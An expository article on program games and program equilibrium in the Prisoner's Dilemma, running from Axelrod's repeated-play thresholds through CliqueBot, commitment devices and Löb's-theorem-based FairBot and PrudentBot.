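# Reading each other's source code as a substitute for repeated play

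## Why cooperation usually needs a future, and what reading code changes

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other programs' source code as input and then chooses that player's move. Economists and computer scientists have studied this setting since the 1980s. The best-known result is that two selfish players who would betray each other in a single encounter can have good reason to cooperate if their programs read each other first.

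That is surprising because the usual explanation of cooperation between selfish players is that they expect to deal with each other again, so anyone who cheats now can expect to be punished later. Reading code would have to sustain cooperation between players who will never meet again.

### A single encounter

The standard model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher invented in about 1950. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R. If both defect, each gets the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives the following table (the row player's payoff comes first).

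| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better either way, so game theorists say that it *dominates* cooperation. The other player faces the same numbers and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

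Axelrod's example is two industrial countries with tariffs on each other's exports. Both would gain from free trade, but whatever the other does, each does better by keeping its own tariff. Any payoffs create this dilemma if T > R > P > S. The definition also requires R to exceed the average of T and S, so that the players can't escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. Here turn-taking averages 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

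The trap also depends on background conditions that Axelrod lists. The players cannot make enforceable threats or promises. They cannot be sure what the other will do on a given move. Neither can eliminate the other, walk away, or change the other's payoffs. He notes that the second condition rules out strategies such as "make the same choice as the other is about to make". A program game removes that condition and, to some extent, the first, since a player who has submitted a program is committed to whatever it does.

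### How much future is enough

Axelrod kept all four conditions and looked for cooperation in repeated play. If two players may meet again, one player's move today can affect how the other behaves later. Axelrod called this influence the shadow of the future. Its strength depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to the current one. It is below 1 because people care less about later payoffs and because the game may end before the next round. A payoff of 1 point in every round is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ). With δ = 0.9, that total is 10, so unbroken mutual cooperation, at 3 points per round, is worth 30.

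Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to a computer tournament to find out which strategies do well in repeated games. He ran a round robin between fourteen entries and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with sixty-two entries, and tit-for-tat won again. He thought it succeeded because it never defects first, retaliates, forgives, and is easy for other players to understand.

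These contestants were programs, but they could not read each other's code. Each had access only to the history of moves so far, so it had to infer its opponent's strategy from those moves and risked being cheated in the meantime.

How large must δ be for the threat of retaliation to work? The simplest case is permanent punishment, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Against it, a player who always cooperates earns R/(1−δ). A player who defects earns T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

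R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. The defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round, so the losses match or outweigh the gain only if each round counts at least half as much as the one before it.

No threat about later rounds can be harsher than this one, because a player can always secure P by defecting. So below 1/2, no punishment can hold two such players to mutual cooperation in every round.

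Tit-for-tat needs more future than that, because it forgives. A player can defect, cooperate once to make amends, and then defect again, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This sequence is worth (T + δS)/(1−δ²). Cooperation is worth R/(1−δ), which is the same as R(1+δ)/(1−δ²), so tit-for-tat deters alternation only if

R(1+δ) ≥ T + δS, which simplifies to δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S).

The defector gains 2 points this round and loses 3 in the next, when it cooperates and gets nothing, so 3δ must be at least 2, which means δ must be at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat must also deter a player who always defects, but that requires a δ of only 1/2, as before. No other strategy needs checking, because tit-for-tat responds only to the previous move, and Axelrod shows that the most effective challenge to it is therefore a repeated pattern of at most two moves.

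The totals against tit-for-tat show the thresholds at work:

| δ | Always cooperate | Alternate, defecting first | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.21 | 5.25 |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 5.95 | 5.67 |
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 7.81 | 6.50 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 26.32 | 14.00 |

At 0.6 constant defection no longer beats cooperation, but alternation still does, by a small margin. At 0.9 cooperation wins comfortably.

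A long future makes cooperation possible but not inevitable. If everyone else always defects, a lone cooperator gets the sucker's payoff at every value of δ.

### Where the future gives out

The most obvious failure is a single meeting. There δ is 0 and the original argument for defection applies unchanged.

Uncertainty about when the game will end sustains cooperation in repeated play. If both players know which round is last, cooperation fails even in a long series. Nothing follows the last round, so both defect in it. In the round before, each expects the other to defect next whatever happens, so cooperating would gain them nothing later, and both defect there as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Two fully rational players who know they will play exactly a hundred rounds therefore cooperate no more than they would in a single round.

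δ often declines during a relationship, and cooperation declines with it. Axelrod cites Caesar's explanation that Pompey's allies deserted him because they thought his prospects hopeless. He also cites the trouble a failing manufacturer has collecting its debts. Even good customers start to find defects in the goods or complain about late delivery once they doubt that they will need this supplier again. Only their estimate of the future has changed, not their character or the original contract.

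A defection that eliminates the other player also undermines the threat of punishment, because it removes the only player who would carry it out. Axelrod assumed that players could not eliminate each other, though elsewhere in the book he mentions that a game's ending might depend on its history, for instance because an unsuccessful player goes bankrupt or dies.

When a player can eliminate the other by defecting, the incentive to cooperate depends on what the survivor earns alone. If that is x points per round, defecting is worth 5 + δx/(1−δ), and cooperation is at least as good only if δ ≥ 2/(5−x). If x is 0, the attacker gives up all future income, and a δ of 0.4 is enough to deter the attack. If x is 2, the threshold rises to 2/3. Once x reaches 3, the survivor does at least as well alone as in partnership, so no discount factor below 1 deters the attack, and even very patient players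 are in the same position as strangers who meet once.

Faster detection helps in some of these situations. Axelrod's short adaptation of *The Evolution of Cooperation* applies this to arms control. The sooner one side can detect a violation, the sooner the next move comes, and the longer the shadow of the future. But the victim still suffers the first defection before it can respond, however fast detection becomes. To avoid this delay, a player would have to respond in the same round as the defection, which requires knowing what the other player is going to do.

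### Programs that read programs

A program game provides this. It starts from an ordinary game of actions, the *base game*, here a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 1 submits a program p₁ and player 2 a program p₂, instead of choosing actions directly. Each program then runs with the other's text as its input and produces a move, and the two moves determine the payoffs from the usual table. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oesterheld (2022) writes player 1's payoff as u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)), where u₁ is player 1's payoff in the base game. Oesterheld traces the idea through work by Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998.

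*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a solution of such a game. It is a set of programs, one for each player, from which no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. This is a Nash equilibrium with programs as the strategies.

The definition has to deal with programs that run forever, since they never produce a move. Tennenholtz uses a small programming language without loops, so every program in it must stop, and gives a very bad payoff to any player who submits a faulty program. Another fix, which Oesterheld allows, is to treat a program that never halts as having made some default move, such as defection.

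The dominance argument for defecting compares the two rows of the table one column at a time, holding the other player's move fixed. In a program game, the other player's *program* is fixed, but its move may depend on what the row player submits. Suppose that player 2's program cooperates exactly when it finds that player 1's program will cooperate with it. Player 1 can then submit a program that cooperates and get 3, or one that defects and get 1, but can no longer get 5 or 0. So "always defect" is no longer the best program against every program, even though defection is still the better action against any given action.

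No program is best against every opponent. One opponent might cooperate only with a certain text X and another only with a different text Y, and a player can't submit both. Axelrod proved something similar for repeated play, where no strategy is best against all others if δ is high enough. When programs can read each other, the best choice depends on the opponent even in a single round.

Readable code adds cooperative equilibria to the game, but mutual defection is still a program equilibrium. If both players submit programs that defect without reading anything, neither gains by switching.

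The rule "cooperate exactly when the other will cooperate" sounds circular when both programs follow it, and a working program has to decide in a finite number of steps. Tennenholtz's solution avoids this circularity by having each program cooperate only with an exact copy of itself.

This relies on a fact about computers that Tennenholtz takes from John von Neumann's early description of them. A program is both a set of instructions for a machine to execute and a string of characters that any program can open and compare with another string. When a person promises "I will cooperate if you will", the listener cannot inspect the intention behind the words. When a program implements that promise, the other player can read the text that will produce the behaviour.

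A program of this kind also needs access to its own source code. It needs the code to compare with the opponent's when checking whether the opponent is a copy, and to supply as the opponent's input when working out how the opponent will respond to it. The easy way to provide this access is to build it into the rules. Tennenholtz's language has a keyword that refers to the program in which it appears, and Oesterheld assumes that each program receives its own source code along with the opponent's.

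The rules don't have to be so generous. At first sight a program can't contain its own full text, because the quotation would have to be as long as the whole program and leave no room for anything else. The way round this is to store part of the text once and use it twice. An English sentence can do it:

*Print the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

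Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the entire line, including the instruction. Programmers call a program that prints its own code this way a quine. A program can also build its own code by this method and, instead of printing it, compare it with the opponent's code or pass it along as an input. According to Oesterheld, all the results in that paper still hold if programs see only their opponents' code and reconstruct their own this way.

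So self-reference is not an obstacle. The case for replacing repeated play with readable code depends on two other assumptions that are harder to satisfy.

Using source code as a substitute for repeated play assumes that each side can understand what it reads. Checking whether two files match takes no understanding, but it recognises only one acceptable partner. Anything more flexible requires working out what an unfamiliar program will do, and its author may have had reasons to make that difficult. A reader that understands the program may also find a flaw in it and exploit it.

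The other assumption is that the code a player reads is the code that runs. This holds in Tennenholtz's setting because one computer receives all the programs, lets them read each other and runs them. If two rivals use their own machines, either could show the other a conditional cooperator but run a program that defects. The other side's program would read the displayed code and cooperate, and the cheat would get a payoff of 5. With no second round in which to retaliate, the players are back in the original dilemma unless something, such as hardware that can prove which code it has loaded, guarantees that the displayed program is the one running.

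## Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves

The simplest conditionally cooperative program cooperates only if the other player has submitted exactly the same text. Several people devised this program independently, and researchers now usually call it CliqueBot. It makes precise a kind of conditional promise that philosophers and game theorists had struggled to define.

### Transparent players

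The philosopher David Gauthier called a player *transparent* if others can see its intentions completely. Real people aren't transparent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that they often predict each other well enough to count as at least translucent, and that firms or countries that have to deliberate in public may be easier to read than individuals. Gauthier recommended that such players follow a policy he called constrained maximization: cooperate if the other player would cooperate in return, and otherwise defect.

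Policies that depend on the other player's move don't always determine what the players will do. If one player resolves to copy the other's move, and the other resolves to do the opposite of the first, no pair of moves satisfies both policies. If each resolves to copy the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the policies, which don't determine which outcome occurs.

Nigel Howard, who studied such policies systematically in a 1971 book, avoided the problem by arranging them in levels. At the bottom level, both players choose moves. At the second, one player chooses a rule for responding to the other's move. At the third, the other player chooses a response to each of those rules, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. One player imitates the other's move, and the other cooperates with an imitator and defects against every other rule. But the scheme doesn't specify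 which player takes which role. It also gives no reason to expect a player to carry out a visible intention once that player would do better by ignoring it.

Peter Danielson designed agents as programs, which follow their rules even when breaking them would be advantageous at the time. He wrote a program that approximates constrained maximization and cooperates with itself, but when it meets certain other programs, the two never arrive at a move.

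### From an argument about similarity to a program

The text-comparing program has a different origin, an argument Anatol Rapoport made in 1966 for cooperating even in a single encounter. Rapoport, who later won Axelrod's tournaments with tit-for-tat, reasoned that two fully rational players in the same position will reach the same decision, just as two good students given the same sum will get the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Both players prefer the first, so each should cooperate.

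This argument is hard to assess, because it treats one player's choice as if it settled the other's. J. V. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, sidestepped the puzzles about free will and causation by replacing the players with programs. Instead of assuming that the players know each other to be rational, he assumed that they know each other's algorithms. He credited the idea to K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. (A Gödel number encodes a whole program as a single number.)

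Howard imagined a tournament in which each program receives its opponent's text, but none can recognise individual opponents and so reward or punish their past behaviour. His contestant, MIRROR, is the same program as CliqueBot. Suppose that five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect each play every other contestant once. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each MIRROR earns 3 from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, totalling 17. Each defector earns 1 from each of its nine opponents, totalling 9. With Howard's own payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the totals are 13 for each MIRROR and 9 for each defector.

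MIRROR has an advantage as soon as there are two copies of it. A lone MIRROR among defectors earns the same as they do, whereas a lone tit-for-tat player loses a point to each of them in the first round, because it cooperates before it has any information about its opponent. MIRROR can recognise a copy of itself before the first move. Howard notes that J. Graaskamp's entry in Axelrod's tournament tried to do this from the first 56 moves.

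Howard wrote a self-recognising program in 37 lines of BASIC to show that one could exist. It consists of eighteen lines of instructions, the same eighteen lines stored as data, and a closing line. The program checks another program's text against this pattern and prints whether the two programs are the same. Storing the instructions as data is the quotation trick that lets a program reconstruct its own code.

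As the paper was going to press, Howard discovered that Preston McAfee had already reached the same result and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions". Ariel Rubinstein also discussed the setting in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. Tennenholtz then proved the two theorems that most later work builds on.

Howard argued that two players can use the same subroutine for this game and still be separate individuals, as twins are, because everything else in their programs could differ. This was a reply to the objection that two players with the same program are really a single player, so there is no dilemma between them. The players also don't share their winnings. If they did, each would care about the sum of the two payoffs, and cooperating would be the better move whatever the other did.

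### The program and the proof

In Tennenholtz's small programming language, CliqueBot takes three lines:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO (1,0);
ELSE DO (0,1);
STOP;
```

P1 and P2 are the program texts the two players submitted. CliqueBot's first line compares them as strings of characters. If they match, it plays (1,0), which means cooperating with probability 1 and defecting with probability 0. Otherwise, the second line defects with certainty, and the third line ends the program. Because CliqueBot only compares text, it never has to run or interpret the other program.

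Tennenholtz's first theorem is that the Prisoner's Dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. For the proof, suppose that player 1 submits CliqueBot. If player 2 submits the same text, both comparisons succeed, both programs cooperate, and player 2 gets 3. If player 2 submits anything else, player 1's comparison fails and CliqueBot defects. Player 2 then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, which is at least 2 points less than by submitting CliqueBot. The same reasoning applies to player 1, so neither player gains by switching alone.

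This proof covers every possible program, because CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, regardless of what that program would do. No program can get the temptation payoff of 5 against CliqueBot. CliqueBot can get 5 against a program that always cooperates, because that program isn't a copy and CliqueBot defects against it.

CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates while its opponent defects. Howard compared MIRROR to a hypothetical gene discussed in biology, which gives its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and makes them generous to others with the label. A mutant with the beard but without the generosity could exploit the rest. MIRROR avoids this problem because its label is its own program text, so any program with the same text also behaves the same way, provided that the text on display is the one that runs.

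### Tennenholtz's general theorem

The second theorem extends this to any game with finitely many players and actions. It depends on the *threat point*, the payoff to which the other players can hold a given player whatever that player does. In symbols, player i's threat point is

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where sᵢ is player i's strategy, s₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's and uᵢ is player i's payoff. For each thing that the others might do, find player i's best reply and what it earns. Then let the others choose whatever makes that figure as low as possible. The others may randomise, each independently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 1, because an opponent who defects leaves a player with a choice between 1 and 0.

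Suppose now that the players want some outcome that gives each of them at least their threat point. They all submit one program, which contains the strategy each player should follow and, for every player i, the strategies by which the others hold i to vᵢ. When it runs, the program does the following:

1. It looks up which player it is playing for. Tennenholtz's language has a keyword for this, so identical texts can behave differently for different players.
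2. It compares its own text with each other player's in turn. If player i's text differs, it plays its part in punishing i and stops.
3. If every text matches, it plays its owner's part in the agreed outcome.

The proof has the same form as before. If everyone submits this program, every comparison succeeds and the agreed outcome follows. If player i alone submits something else, all the others detect it and play the punishment. Player i then gets at most vᵢ, which is no more than the agreed payoff, and so gains nothing by switching.

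Conversely, no program equilibrium gives a player less than its threat point. With two players, this follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which gives each player a strategy, possibly random, that guarantees at least the threat point whatever the other does. A player can always submit a program that follows this strategy without reading the opponent's program.

Together, the two halves imply that the payoffs players can reach in program equilibrium are exactly the feasible ones that give each player at least their threat point. Many of these are unequal. If player 1 always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma and player 2 cooperates only half the time, player 1 gets 1.5 on average and player 2 gets 4. Programs can enforce this bargain as firmly as an equal one, because 1.5 is more than player 1's threat point of 1.

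"Feasible" payoffs here are those that the players' programs can reach by randomising privately. Tennenholtz notes that he uses no "convex hull" of programs, so the players can't flip a shared coin to decide which of them gets the better outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, private randomisation already reaches every average payoff that a shared coin could. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that shared coins start to matter when the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating.

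### A shared lottery without a shared coin

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, removed this restriction for two-player games. One of their examples shows what it can cost:

| | Other fights | Other relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can secure 2 by fighting. If a shared coin decided who relinquishes, each would get 5 on average. If they randomise privately instead, they will sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. If each fights with probability p, each gets 2p² + 10p(1−p) on average, which reaches its maximum of 3⅛ at p = 5/8. Kalai and colleagues give the same figure for the best equal payoff that Tennenholtz's theorem allows in a close variant of this game.

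Players can submit *commitment devices*, which generalise programs. A device fixes its owner's action in response to the opponent's device, rather than to the action that device produces. This avoids the circularity that arose with the transparent players. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. A newspaper could prevent this by accepting only advertisements that determine a price in response to every possible rival advertisement.

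In the main construction, each player submits three things: a description of the lottery it wants, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. Suppose the lottery has player 1 fight and player 2 relinquish when the fractional part is below 0.5, and the reverse otherwise. If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the fractional part is 0.3, and player 1 fights. If the descriptions differ, both players get their fallback actions, which each has chosen at random so as to hold the other to its threat point.

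Neither player can rig the draw, because the remainder is uniformly random as long as one of the numbers is, whatever the other number is. A player who submits a different description is punished. One set of devices can therefore support every average payoff that a shared lottery can produce, as long as each player gets at least its threat point. The construction needs infinitely many devices because the lotteries may use any probabilities, but a finite set is enough if the probabilities are all multiples of 1/n.

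A player may decline to commit and instead play an ordinary action, and the opponent's device can't detect which action that is. Tennenholtz's result covers fewer payoffs because he considers only equilibria in which each player submits one definite program. In the construction by Kalai and colleagues, the players choose their devices at random, which makes the shared lottery possible.

Devices that read each other can also pass on information. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure that is equally likely to be at player 1's home, at player 2's home or at a third place. Each player knows only whether it is at their own home, and both are needed to dig it up. Without communicating, they can meet at the right place at most two times in three. Suppose each player can instead choose between a stubborn device, which always goes to its owner's home, and a flexible one. The flexible device goes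 to the other player's home if it meets a stubborn device and to the third place if it meets a flexible one. If each player chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their own home, they always meet at the right place.

*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the general result to games with private information. In these games, the agreed payoffs must also ensure that no player gains by misrepresenting what it knows.

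### Compared with repeated play

These results are closely related to the *folk theorem*, which states that in an infinitely repeated game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their threat point. *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) explains that the usual proof relies on trigger strategies, which follow the agreed plan until someone deviates and then hold that player to their threat point. Permanent punishment in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is one example, and Tennenholtz's program is a trigger strategy for a single encounter.

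| | Repeated game | Program game |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence of a deviation** | Moves already made | The submitted text |
| **First payoff from deviating** | Up to the temptation payoff | At most the threat point |
| **When punishment falls** | In later rounds | In the same move |
| **Weight on the future** | δ above a threshold | None needed |
| **Must the punisher survive?** | Yes | No |
| **How players share unequal outcomes** | By taking turns | By a lottery |

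The rows about timing show why the discount factor δ doesn't matter in a program game. The opponent's program reads the deviating program's text before choosing its move, so a defector has no first-round gain that later losses would need to outweigh.

This helps most against an attack that eliminates the other player, who in repeated play could not punish the attacker afterwards. In a program game, the punishment happens at the same time as the attack, so the attacker still suffers it even if the punisher ends up bankrupt or dead.

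Punishing also takes less resolve. In many games the harshest punishment hurts the punisher as well, and once the damage is done there is little reason to go through with it except to discourage the next deviation. A player who has submitted a program has no opportunity to reconsider. (In the Prisoner's Dilemma the issue hardly comes up, because the punishment is to defect, which is the better action anyway.)

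### When the weak player cannot punish

Under both theorems, a player's agreed payoff must be at least its threat point. This matters a lot when the players have unequal power. Suppose a strong player can attack a weak one or keep the peace, and the weak player can fight or keep the peace. The strong player's payoff is listed first.

| | Weak keeps the peace | Weak fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong keeps the peace** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
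| **Strong attacks** | 4, 0 | 4, 1 |

The strong player gets 4 by attacking, no matter what the weak player does, so its threat point is 4. Peace gives it only 3. If the weak player submits a program that keeps the peace with an exact copy of itself and fights everyone else, the strong player will read that program, submit one that attacks, and get 4. No other program the weak player could submit would prevent this. In this game the strong player gets 4 only if it is certain to attack, so it attacks in every program equilibrium.

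Repeated play wouldn't keep the peace either if the strong player could attack on the same terms in every round. Reading code removes the delay between an offence and its punishment, but it doesn't give the weak player a way to punish the strong one.

Now suppose that fighting back reduces the attacker's payoff from 4 to 2. The most the strong player can get against a weak player who fights is then 2, so its threat point falls to 2 and peace at 3 becomes a program equilibrium. The weak player only has to be able to do enough damage during the attack, whether or not it survives.

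A weak player may also be able to secure peace by giving the strong player some of its points. Suppose the payoffs are those in the original table, but the rules also let the weak player transfer 1.5 points. Peace with this transfer gives the strong player 4.5 and the weak player 1.5, which exceed their threat points of 4 and 1. A pair of programs can therefore sustain this form of cooperation, which closely resembles extortion, by making the transfer conditional on the strong player submitting the peaceful text.

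### Agreeing on a text

Even when players can punish defection enough to sustain cooperation, CliqueBot produces cooperation only if both players submit it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because a player who switches to CliqueBot alone still gets a payoff of 1.

The players also have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria, although decentralised, require a lot of coordination because there are so many of them. They compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts. Each may sign any contract, but the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking to each other, but probably will if they can talk, even without making binding promises.

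CliqueBot allows cooperation without repeated play, but the players usually need some earlier contact to agree on a program. That may involve hard bargaining. If one player submits a program for payoffs of 3 each and the other submits one for payoffs of 1.5 and 4, each program treats the other as a deviator because their texts differ, and both players get 1.

Two of these programs will defect against each other if their text differs at all, even if they follow the same strategy. Howard pointed out that anyone can copy his program, insert extra spaces in one line, change the stored copy of that line to match, and get a new program that recognises itself but not the original. If ten contestants split evenly between the two versions and each plays all the others once, each scores 3 points against each of the four opponents using the same version and 1 point against each of the other five, for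 a total of 17. If all ten had used the same version, each would have scored 27.

He suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could then differ elsewhere, but each would have to work out which subroutine determines the other's move, because a cheat could include the right subroutine and never call it. He also observed that two different programs could each recognise the other, which would extend cooperation to partners whose exact text the author had anticipated.

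A more natural rule would be to cooperate with any program that behaves the same way, however it is written. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge considered this rule and pointed out that no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave the same way. A program that tolerates differences in code therefore has to use a weaker test, such as looking for evidence of how the other program will move against it.

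## Programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate

A mathematical proof is the best possible evidence of what a program will do. *FairBot* is a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Because the proof is about the opponent's behaviour, FairBot can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own, whereas CliqueBot requires an exact copy.

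Barasz, Christiano and colleagues built a theory of such programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues credit the theory's central result to an unpublished 2012 draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

FairBot cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that the opponent will cooperate, and defects against one that always defects, because there is no such proof.

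The outcome is much harder to see when FairBot meets another FairBot. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Neither contains an instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to go in a circle and fail.

Two FairBots with a limited search cooperate, though almost everyone expects them to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what they would do. None of them gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first, and neither did he. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted defection.

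### Proofs about proofs

A formal proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The programs in this literature use Peano Arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) or an extension of it. Arithmetic is enough for reasoning about software because every program can be encoded as a number, so a claim about what the program does can be written as a claim about numbers. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so FairBot can go through all possible strings of symbols and check whether each one is a proof that the opponent cooperates.

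Proofs have code numbers too, so the system can express claims about what it can prove. Logicians write □X for "X has a proof in this system". The statement □X → X means "if X has a proof, X is true".

*Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that if the system proves □X → X, then it proves X itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove □X → X for every X.

Critch illustrates this with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the system could prove the seemingly harmless claim "if the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

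The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, built with the same quotation trick that lets a program print its own source code. Suppose the system proves □X → X, and let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, then X is true."

1. If Ψ has a proof, the system can check that proof and so prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with Ψ itself gives a proof of X. So if Ψ has a proof, X has a proof.
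2. By assumption, if X has a proof, X is true. So if Ψ has a proof, X is true.
3. This is exactly what Ψ states, so the reasoning so far is a proof of Ψ.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and by step 2, X is true.

The system can carry out all four steps, so it proves X. Critch and colleagues compare Löb's theorem to a self-fulfilling prophecy and recall a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used the theorem to argue that the cure must work.

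### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues derive mutual cooperation as follows:

1. □B → A, because the first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the second will.
2. □A → B, for the same reason with the roles reversed.
3. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
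4. A proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of A and a proof of B.
5. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

The first five lines follow from the two programs' code and elementary logic, so Peano Arithmetic proves them. Since line 6 guarantees that the proofs exist, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate.

The same argument doesn't show that both programs defect. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, and defects if it doesn't find one. Neither program looks for a proof that both defect, so such a proof would not affect what they do.

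This derivation doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, so the extra spaces that would make copies of Howard's program defect against each other make no difference to FairBots. FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, as do FairBots that use different proof systems, if the systems have enough in common for the argument to work. The systems' axioms may even contradict each other.

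FairBot is also unexploitable if its proof system is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and soundness guarantees that the opponent does. The opponent gets 3 if FairBot cooperates and at most 1 if FairBot defects. A player facing FairBot can't do better than submit FairBot as well, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. An unsound system would remove this protection. In the worst case, the system is inconsistent and proves every statement, including that a program that always defects will cooperate.

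Critch considers an objection to this kind of cooperation. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and display their moves at the same moment. Once the first has found its proof, nothing the second displays can change the first one's move, so the second would seem to gain by displaying "defect" and collecting 5.

He replies that this outcome is logically impossible. A program that switched at the last moment would be a different program, and the first FairBot would have found no proof that the second cooperates. The second player's code affects the first player's move when the first program reads it, before either program displays a move. This reply depends on the second computer running the code that the first program read.

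### Taking advantage of unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could safely have got 5. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They counter the feeling that defecting here would be unkind with the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks the host should repay the virus by spreading it. If the host cared about the welfare of viruses, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

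*PrudentBot* cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cannot be exploited, for the same reason as FairBot, and it cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

A second test of this kind is necessary because a program that checks only how opponents behave towards itself cannot distinguish a FairBot that provably cooperates with it from an unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues prove that any program in their framework that makes only this check and provably cooperates with FairBot must also cooperate with unconditional cooperators.

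The second test requires a stronger proof system. FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that the defector will cooperate. To show that FairBot passes the test, PrudentBot must prove that no such proof exists. That amounts to proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system would prove anything.

Kurt Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. This follows from Löb's theorem when X is a contradiction. Since X is false, □X → X means that X has no proof, or equivalently that the system is consistent. If the system proved □X → X, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove X.

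PrudentBot therefore runs its second test in a system called PA+1, which consists of Peano Arithmetic and one extra axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. In PA+1, the proof is short:

1. Peano Arithmetic proves that a constant defector defects.
2. If it also proved that the defector cooperates, it would be inconsistent, which the extra axiom rules out.
3. So there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and FairBot defects against it.

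FairBot passes the second test, and the rest of the argument is the same as for two FairBots. If PrudentBot ran both tests in Peano Arithmetic, it would not even cooperate with itself.

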